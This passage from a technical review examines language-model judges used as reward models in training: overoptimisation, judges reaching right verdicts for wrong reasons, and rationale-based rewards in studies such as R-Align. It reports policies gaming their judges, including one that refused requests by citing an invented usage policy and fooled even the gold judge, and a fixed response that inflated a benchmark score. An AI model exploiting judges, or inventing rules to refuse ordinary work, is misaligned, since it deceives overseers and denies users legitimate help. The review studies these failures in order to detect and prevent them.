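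Having the judge write its own answer first can work well when that answer is independent of the policy's. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a judge on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The judge accepted 72% of them when asked to recompute the solution as part of its check, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view. Zhou notes that this protection depends on the policy's answer not influencing the judge's, and in the video example the judge's answer was clearly influenced. Essays also have no final answer that the judge could commit to and compare.

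### Benchmarks with a language model as judge

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had already shown that text deliberately written to fool the judge could inflate such benchmarks. One fixed response, unrelated to any of the questions, scored 83.0 on the original Arena-Hard. Meta's policies instead learned their exploits through ordinary training against other judges, so a developer could publish an inflated score without knowing it.

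Even without an exploit, individual verdicts on Arena-Hard are unstable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeat 500 comparisons between GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini with nothing changed. The outcome differed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, which was enough to place GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three runs.

Random changes in verdicts mostly cancel out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. An exploit moves many verdicts in the same direction, so using more prompts only narrows the margin of error around the wrong score. The pairwise policy's 86.2%, for instance, had a margin of error of less than two points.

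Yorke also points out that Arena-Hard's documentation treats Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. Liu and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1 because its clearer version numbers make results easier to reproduce. They report no scores under Gemini, so we don't know whether their policies would fool the official judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that a model from another company lacks.

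### Learning the gold judge's weaknesses

Liu and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why reasoning judges led to such high gold scores. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge and the outcome for the policies trained with it.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
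| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B reasoning, distilled, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Declined more than with 200 tokens |
| 8B reasoning, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 4B reasoning, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

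The GRPO-only judges learned to reason without seeing the gold judge's reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, this lowered agreement by less than a point, but policies trained with it overoptimised much as those trained with non-reasoning judges did. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge.

A less favourable explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, such as a readiness to believe claims about usage policies. A policy that learns to fool the imitator will then often fool the original. A judge trained with GRPO alone develops weaknesses of its own, and a policy that exploits those loses gold score. If this is right, distillation made attacks on the training judge more likely to work on the gold judge, but did little to make the training judge harder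 to fool. The results fit both explanations. Human ratings of policies trained with each kind of judge would help to distinguish them, but the study has none.

In the rubric experiment, the gold judge wrote a list of marking criteria for each request. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge received these lists both while it was being trained and while it was used to train the policy. Before fine-tuning, the lists raised its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, it had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still overoptimised. The gold judge wrote each list from the request alone, so the lists could convey its standards but not how it reasoned about a particular answer.

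To vary the length of reasoning, Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason with low, medium or high effort, then trained 8-billion-parameter judges on its output. For low and medium effort, they kept only examples where the gold judge gave the same score as it did with high effort. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high training scores sooner than those trained with the 200-token judge, and their gold scores suffered more. The 200-token judge produced policies with higher gold scores, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average these scored lower than policies trained with the longest reasoning.

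Longer reasoning may help a judge detect crude tricks. It also gives the judge more of the gold judge's reasoning to imitate, so either effect could explain these results. They do show that a distilled judge needs more than the gold judge's scores and a short justification to produce the highest gold scores.

### Why the gold score hid the failure

As with the pothole answer to Gao and colleagues' riddle, the proxy and the gold standard shared a blind spot. Let q be the true quality of an answer, c the error that both judges make, and u and v the errors that only the training judge and only the gold judge make:

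training score = q + c + u

gold score = q + c + v

difference = u − v

The shared error c cancels out of the difference between the two judges' scores. If users would give the refusal 1 out of 9 and both judges give it 9, then c is 8 but the difference is zero. Training rewards any increase in q, c or u, but only an increase in u widens the difference.

In Meta's experiment, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges mostly exploited errors that the gold judge did not make, so their falling gold scores revealed the problem. The Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge exploited an error that the gold judge also made, so it succeeded by the study's chosen measure, and the problem was visible only in its answers.

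*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends the use of gold judges while acknowledging that its own "is not ground truth". It argues that a fixed bias in either judge shifts a whole curve by a constant and so cannot create or remove a divergence during training. This is correct for a fixed bias, but in Meta's run the error grew in both judges as the policy learned to use the invented rule.

Using a gold judge from another model family may reduce the shared error. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used criteria written by physicians to test policies trained to give medical advice. A judge from the same family as the training judge found that the answers had got worse, but by less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another family, found. After training, the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on nearly half of the criteria, up from about a quarter before training.

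Judges from different families can still share errors. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy, measured against an answer key not used in training, stayed near 20%, while the share of answers the Qwen judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers written before training and 57% of those written after, and Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 55%. The experiment suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When the policy could reason, the gap between accepted and correct answers was much smaller.

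Liu and colleagues suggest a panel of judges as one possible defence, but the members of a panel need to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The items were questions about how one sentence relates to another, and nobody had trained a policy to write them. Zhou's results suggest that training against a judge can make shared errors more common.

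Liu and colleagues also propose adversarial training, in which the judge learns from examples of the exploits. The labels for those examples could not come from gpt-oss-120b, which would give many of the refusals a 9 and teach the next judge to do the same. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling all their empty responses as failures. Refusals need more careful labelling because some requests do call for one, and the correct label depends on whether the rule the answer cites exists.

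## Two judges of equal accuracy with opposite effects in training

In Meta's experiments, the judge that agreed most closely with the gold judge still led its policies to overoptimise. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), working mainly at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, describe a simpler case of the same problem in *R-Align*. Two judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but a policy improved when it trained with one and collapsed when it trained with the other. The researchers attribute the difference to how often each judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

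### One policy, two judges

The first judge was RRM-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model from *Reward Reasoning Model*. It was trained with rewards based only on its verdicts. The second was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. Each benchmark asks the judge to pick the better of two answers.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
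| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO on prompts from a public collection of human conversations. Another StepFun model had written a reference answer to each prompt. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. To stop the policy from winning by writing more, they also gave −1 to any answer that exceeded the reference's length by more than a set limit, which fell from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones.

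The reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy's average score on conversation, science, code and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

RRM-32B had worked well in its developers' tests. In one, it labelled the better answer in pairs drawn from 80,000 prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B trained on those labels with DPO. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3 to 55.4, compared with 51.9 when GPT-4o supplied the labels. But RRM-32B labelled a fixed set of answers, so the policy never trained against it directly.

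Other developers had already warned against choosing a judge by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced one of the three benchmarks, concludes that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce policies with higher Arena-Hard scores, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), one reason is that accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do no damage to training and a few help it. Weighting errors by their harm usually predicted policy performance better than accuracy did, but the prediction could still be weak.

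### Measuring spurious correctness

Lai and colleagues illustrate their explanation with the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Answer A sympathises and gives some advice in bullet points. Answer B explains the anxiety in clinical terms and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers A, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan, whereas the reference rationale cites A's empathy. If sympathetic answers often use bullet points, this judge will do well on a benchmark, but a policy can earn reward from it by putting cold advice in bullet points.

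To count such cases, they attached a reference rationale to every comparison in the three benchmarks and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, as the meta-judge. It works in three stages:

1. It reads the reference rationale and extracts the factors that decided the comparison, ignoring general praise.
2. It checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names those factors.
3. It passes or fails the rationale.

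If the reference rejects an answer for a mathematical error and the judge rejects it for its tone, the judge's rationale fails even though the verdicts match. Rationales that invent a fault or vaguely call one answer "more detailed" also fail.

Two measures follow from these decisions:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failed rationale / all correct verdicts

fidelity score = correct verdicts with a passed rationale / all comparisons

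The fidelity score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3 this gives 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B, a 14-point gap despite nearly equal accuracy. Despite its name, the score does not measure whether a rationale is faithful.

The table gives the rate of spurious correctness for these two judges and for several other models.

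| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The more capable models, among the best available in late 2025, generally had lower rates. Reasoning before answering lowered GPT-5's HelpSteer3 rate from 20.5% to 11.7% but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9% to 29.5%.

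RRM-32B's high rate may partly reflect its output format. It deliberates at length and then often adds little besides the verdict. In one example in *Reward Reasoning Model*, a single sentence follows the deliberation. Lai and colleagues do not specify whether the meta-judge read the deliberation or only the closing text. If it read only the closing text, it would have failed some rationales for leaving out the deciding factor, even when the deliberation included it.

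### Training on the verdict, then on both

Lai and colleagues then trained their own judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The training data combined public preference pairs on general requests, code and mathematics with the training portion of HelpSteer3. They rewarded one version of each judge only for its verdict, giving 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it did not.

For the 14B judge, this raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% and spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The judge was right for an accepted reason in 44.5% of comparisons before training and 40.1% afterwards, so the whole gain in accuracy came from verdicts with failed rationales. The other two benchmarks show the same pattern. This fits the earlier argument that a reward for the verdict favours any cue that predicts the labels. The 8B judge's spurious correctness changed much less, falling from 45.8% to 44.6%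 on HelpSteer3 and rising by one or two points on the other benchmarks.

The second version of each judge received a reward of 1 only if the verdict was correct and the rationale passed the meta-judge, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge writes eight rationales for one comparison and all eight reach the right verdict. Verdict-only training gives each of them a 1. If only three name the deciding factor, the new reward gives those three a 1 and the other five a 0.

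| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| 8B, verdict-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| 14B, verdict-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

The new reward substantially reduced spurious correctness without lowering accuracy on HelpSteer3. The better judge still failed the rationale check on 29% of its correct verdicts.

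The R-Align judges may have improved because they learned to look for sound reasons, or because the reference rationales, written by Gemini 3 Pro, gave them access to a stronger model's knowledge. The verdict-only judges did not learn from these rationales. A third judge trained only to imitate the rationales would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

### What happened to the policies

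Each of the six judges then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy, in the same way as before. The meta-judge was not used at this stage, so the policy's reward depended only on the finished judge's verdict and the length limit. Five of the eight tests have fixed answers or automatic checks: two years of the AIME mathematics competition, graduate-level science questions, programming problems and precise formatting instructions. A language model scores the answers in the other three, which are WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge. The table shows the average score for each group.

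| Judge used in training | Five checkable tests | Three tests scored by a model | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict-only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

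At both sizes, the R-Align judge produced a better policy than the verdict-only judge on each group of tests. But no judge raised the average on the checkable tests. With the 14B R-Align judge, the scores for mathematics, science, code and formatting each fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points during training. All of the improvement came from the tests that a language model scored, including Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2.

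An innocent explanation is that the training prompts were conversational and the starting policy was already strong at mathematics, so one would expect it to improve mainly in conversation. Lai and colleagues see the small losses elsewhere as a success, because training on preferences often damages other skills. For example, training with the 8B verdict-only judge cut the policy's score on the 2025 AIME from 67.6 to 58.3, while training with the R-Align judge cut it only to 64.2. Each AIME has just 30 problems, so the gap between the two policies is about two problems.

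The improvement in conversation is harder to verify. *R-Align* does not name the models that scored these tests. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's report on a model released in the same month, used GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard and o3-mini for MultiChallenge. If Lai and colleagues did the same, their Arena-Hard scores came from the model that had rated Meta's refusing policy so highly. They report no human ratings of the policies. No 14B judge was best on all three tests, and the untrained one led on MultiChallenge, with 58.6 against 55.7 for R-Align.

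### How much the correlation shows

The paper's main statistical evidence is the correlation, across judges, between benchmark results and the average score of the policy each judge trained. On HelpSteer3, this correlation was 0.947 for the fidelity score and 0.366 for accuracy, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The other benchmarks gave similar results.

The coefficients appear to come from only seven judges, the six in the table above plus RRM-32B. RRM-32B has fairly high accuracy but very low fidelity, and the policy trained with it is poor, so including it weakens the correlation between accuracy and policy performance and strengthens the one between fidelity and policy performance. Recalculating both from the published scores without RRM-32B gives different results.

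| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, as published | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy, as published | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but accuracy now seems to have some predictive value too. With six judges from one model family, the remaining difference could easily be chance. The difference also depends on the tests that a language model scored. If policy quality is measured only by the average on the five checkable tests, the HelpSteer3 correlations for these six judges fall to 0.32 for fidelity and 0.42 for accuracy.

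The published table of policy scores leaves out the RRM-32B policy. Assuming an average score of about 54.8 for this policy reproduces five of the six published coefficients almost exactly. That score is slightly above the policy's starting score of 53.9, so either the policy had improved and then lost most of its gains, or the correlation uses a version saved before the worst of the decline.

Lai and colleagues state that spurious correctness directly drives the decline of policies. The comparison that suggested this was not controlled, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size, underlying model and training. Their controlled runs offer only partial support. Verdict-only training raised the 14B judge's spurious correctness by seven points on HelpSteer3, but the policy trained with that judge scored 59.4, about the same as the 59.1 scored by the policy trained with the untrained judge.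 The paper also prints no answers from the collapsed policy, so we cannot tell whether it had learned to exploit a superficial cue such as formatting, or something else.

### Whose reasons count as correct

Each comparison in HelpSteer3 had comments from three people, which Gemini 3 Pro merged into one rationale. It was instructed to treat their findings as true. RewardBench 2, PPE-Preference and most of the training sets supply only labels, so Gemini 3 Pro saw the preferred answer and wrote reasons for it. If it found no important difference between the answers, it was instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone or brevity justified the label.

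This is the rationalisation that had worked poorly for Mahan and colleagues. The risk is greatest on PPE-Preference, where Gemini 3 Pro's own judgements matched only 62.7% of the labels. For more than a third of the comparisons, it therefore argued for an answer it would not have chosen. A judge could fail the check on these items just because it did not give the same reason as Gemini. The results on HelpSteer3 are more persuasive because the references are based on people's comments, and there too RRM-32B did much worse than Qwen3-14B.

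Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the benchmark's references, decided which rationales matched them, and competed as a judge. It had the lowest rates of any judge, which may partly reflect agreement with itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a study from Alibaba, measured the same thing on HelpSteer3 by comparing rationales directly with the human comments. It found flawed reasons behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, compared with 12.4% in *R-Align*, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on the standard. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also use human-written reasons as their standard in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

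To validate the meta-judge, people assessed 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct HelpSteer3 verdicts against the same references. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions matched theirs well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. This shows that Gemini 3 Pro can detect whether two rationales agree, but not that the references were right, because the people were comparing against them too.

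Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can have several valid reasons and that a strict match could penalise a good one, but they consider this more a theoretical problem than a practical one. The strongest models rarely fail the check, which suggests to them that good preference data has a fairly objective logic. The low failure rates of GPT-5 and Claude, which did not write the references, support this. But strong models may also write fuller rationales that mention more of the possible reasons. They would then pass more often even if the reference had picked one of several valid reasons at random.

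A judge that is rewarded for mentioning the right reasons can also exploit the reward by mentioning many reasons. The developers at Alibaba first rewarded their judge for the share of human criticisms that its rationale covered. The judge learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. They then switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points. The meta-judge in *R-Align* rejects invented reasons, but its instructions don't penalise a long list of true but trivial ones.

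Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to use throughout training, so gpt-oss-120b was the meta-judge for that stage. Its decisions matched Gemini's more closely than those of three Qwen3 models did, with F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91. As the gold judge in Meta's experiment, the same model accepted an invented usage policy. That weakness probably mattered less here, because comparing a rationale with a reference is easier than scoring an essay, and the answers it was given came from fixed datasets.

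### Meta-judges without a reference

Reference rationales are expensive, so a meta-judge that could assess reasons without one would be useful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested two models on a small sample of 49 rationales that its researchers had labelled by hand as correct or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% of them correctly on its own and 92% when it compared their main points with a human's. GPT-5 mini classified 49% correctly on its own, which is no better than chance, and 86% with the human's reasons.

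The same study trained a small meta-judge on the human comments and then used it where no comments existed. When the meta-judge stayed fixed, its accuracy fell as the judge in training began to write different kinds of rationale. Retraining the meta-judge alongside the judge prevented this drop.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to the use of references on principle. A rationale can differ from the reference and be valid, or resemble it and rest on unsupported claims. Their alternative breaks the rationale into separate claims and calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

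- Soundness measures whether the answers support each claim and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the rationale addresses. Another model lists these issues without seeing the rationale or verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, given fixed weights for criteria such as correctness and clarity.

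The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average, so two good scores cannot make up for a bad one. When several rationales reach the right verdict, the judge is trained to prefer the best of them to the worst. Among judges based on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of rationales containing a conclusion that did not follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%.

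Sun and colleagues also retested the 8B judge from *R-Align*. When they swapped the order of the two answers, it picked the same answer in only 72.2% of HelpSteer3 comparisons. Some of the changes may be random, but position bias probably explains others. Their own judge, also built on Qwen3-8B, picked the same answer in 81.4%. They did not train a policy with either judge, so their results do not show which would better resist overoptimisation. They also caution that their scores do not establish that a rationale is faithful.

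### Evidence from other training runs

Two other projects trained policies with judges whose reasons had been checked. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained one policy with a judge rewarded for matching human reasons and another with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts. Four models from different companies compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard. The first policy won 52% of the comparisons on average and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. In developing *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun used a meta-judge to reduce the judge's training reward when it based a correct preference on flawed logic. Policies trained with the resulting judge scored between 0.5% and 3% higher on every benchmark. Both results are consistent with those of *R-Align*, but the runs lasted only 100 and 200 steps, and some of the exploits in earlier sections took much longer to appear.

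Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that judges with better rationales did not always produce better policies. They trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons with judges that answered true or false. Yet in seven of eight settings, the rating judges' rationales supported their verdicts less often than the true-or-false judges' did. Ratings probably helped because they separated answers that true-or-false verdicts left tied, and a group of tied answers gives GRPO no training signal.

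They also changed whether the judge wrote its verdict or its rationale first. Judges that gave the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, though often by small margins. In seven of eight settings, their rationales also supported their verdicts more often than those of judges that reasoned first. A rationale written after the verdict cannot have produced it, so checking that the two agree can favour explanations that played no part in the decision.

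## Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

For much of their data, Lai and colleagues compared a judge's rationale with reasons written by another language model. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used reasons given by people instead. The paper came out in February 2026 and appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, that July. Wang and colleagues measured the rationale consistency of existing models, which is the share of the human reasons that a judge also gives. They then built a related score into the reward for training new judges.

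### From comments to a list of reasons

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a collection of more than 40,000 examples that Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). The Qwen team took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general requests, code, science and languages other than English. GPT-5 rewrote the experts' comments on each comparison as a list of separate faults. The team told it to keep specific problems supported by the text of the answers, merge duplicates, drop vague or contradictory remarks, and add no opinions of its own. Each list has three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4. The researchers read 93 of the lists and found that they reflected the original comments.

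The judge under test lists its reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. A meta-judge scores how well each human reason matches one of the judge's, from 0 to 1. A full score requires the same point with its key details, so calling a story illogical without saying where scores 0.

Each reason can count only once. Otherwise, a judge could write "B follows the instructions better" and get credit for every instruction that A had broken. The score for a comparison uses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and rationale consistency is the average over N comparisons:

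rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (total score of the best pairing / number of human reasons)

In one example, experts found three faults in a piece of fan fiction, including a dragon that shared its name with an existing character. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned the dragon, Hinata, but did not explain why the name was confusing. It scored 0.25 for that fault and zero for the other two, so its consistency was 0.25/3, or 8.3%. Every judge in the tests had to give the same number of reasons, so none could raise its score by listing more.

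### Two judges and one advertisement

Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with a request for advertisements for a product called Tips. The user wants the advertisements to say that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and adds "count limit 100". Answer A contains four slogans with hashtags, while Answer B contains three slogans under a heading that gives their length as fewer than 100 characters. The experts, o3-mini and o3 (both OpenAI models) all preferred B.

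| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out playing "in advance" | Missed | Matched |
| **Rationale consistency** | **0%** | **75%** |

o3-mini praised B for mentioning the character limit, using emojis and labelling its options. It gave no sign of having checked the length of either answer. If those reasons did produce its verdict, a policy could earn reward from it by writing "under 100 characters" above a slogan of any length.

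The human list also depends on interpretation. The user did not say whether the limit was in characters or words. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters, but only if their hashtags are counted, and the whole answer has about 65 words. A judge that took the limit to mean words could reasonably leave out the third reason, and would lose a quarter of the available score.

### Nineteen models

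Across 19 models released over the previous year, consistency generally rose with accuracy, but some models with similar accuracy had very different consistency. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, yet its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was likewise less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro. The best models had a consistency of only about 0.4, meaning they matched fewer than two of the 4.4 reasons on an average list.

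Wang and colleagues see this ceiling as evidence that models still judge differently from people. But the ceiling is hard to interpret because they do not report how well one expert's reasons would match another's. A judge can also score low despite having a good reason. In the Tips example, a judge that named only the missing product would score 25%, even though that fault alone might justify the verdict. Lai and colleagues instead asked whether a rationale named the deciding factors, and by that standard GPT-5 had acceptable reasons for 88% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts.

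Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The study measures only the overlap between two lists, so it does not show this kind of intent. A simpler explanation is that some correct verdicts are lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* supports this explanation, because correct results with faulty reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems, where a guess seldom succeeds.

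### How stable the measure is

Wang and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with DeepSeek-R1 as meta-judges to check whether the scores depended on the choice of meta-judge. The two gave nearly identical consistency scores, with an R² of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006. Wang and colleagues also built a second benchmark of 207 creative writing comparisons, with reasons from different annotators. The evaluated models ranked in much the same order on both benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place in creative writing. The second benchmark excludes comparisons on which the three annotators disagreed, so it leaves out the cases where human judgment is least settled.

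These checks show that a model's average score is stable, but a training reward also has to be right about individual rationales, which is harder. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested a similar measure, the share of human criticisms that a rationale covered, on 49 hand-labelled rationales. The measure classified 94% of them correctly when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, but only 76% when GPT-4o mini did.

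One of the Qwen team's published matches seems generous. A user wanted to stop a Python conversion tool from adding one kind of import, and the experts criticised answer A because its method did not target those imports. The judge wrote that A should have mentioned adjusting imports by hand, and was credited with making the same point.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Wang and colleagues then trained judges from two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, using GRPO and the human reasons in HelpSteer3. One version of each judge received a reward only for the verdict. The other received a hybrid reward:

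reward = average precision of the reasons × verdict correctness

Verdict correctness is 1 or 0. To calculate average precision, the program goes down the judge's list and, at each reason that matches a human one, works out what fraction of the reasons so far have matched. It adds these fractions and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge matches three of them, in positions 1, 2 and 4. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. With the same three reasons in positions 3, 4 and 5, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The judge therefore gets a higher reward when the matching reasons come earlier in its list.

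Because the two parts of the reward are multiplied, a judge gets no reward for a correct verdict with bad reasons, or for good reasons followed by the wrong verdict. If the parts were added, it could still get some reward in both cases. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewarding good reasons even when the verdict was wrong lowered the judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks, though only from 63.4% to 62.8%.

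A drawback of multiplication is that a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. The judge therefore gets no reward for a correct verdict based on something the experts did not list.

The hybrid reward produced more accurate judges on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
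| 14B, verdict-only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14B, hybrid | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30B, verdict-only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30B, hybrid | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The larger judge gained most on JudgeBench's code questions, where its score rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, while its score on the mathematics questions did not change. Wang and colleagues also report that this judge outscored every other judge they listed, but such rankings are less reliable than a comparison of two judges with the same training. For example, they list the judge GRAM-R² at 85.7% on RM-Bench, while Sun and colleagues measured 69.8%, perhaps with different settings or another version.

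The two rewards had opposite effects on rationale consistency.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Verdict-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 comparisons | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

As with the 14B judge in *R-Align*, training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. Both versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed the decline. DeepSeek-R1 classified the individual reasons by flaw. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to almost zero with the hybrid reward. But the gain in consistency hardly carried over to creative writing, where the hybrid reward mainly prevented the decline.

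Wang and colleagues also trained a policy for 90 steps with each version of the 30B judge. The policy's score on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1% with the hybrid judge. On hard prompts, it rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, but the margins of error of the last two scores overlap. The creative writing result favours the hybrid judge, but a language model graded the responses, and Meta's refusing policy had scored higher on the same test. Wang and colleagues report only final scores, so it is unclear whether either policy had begun to overoptimise.

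### Copying the wording of human reasons

A score for reasons is itself a proxy that a model can exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a system whose explanations matched human ones 23.1% of the time before a change to its prompt and 80.0% after, although it had become no better at identifying defects. Wahi originally described this case in an earlier field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026).

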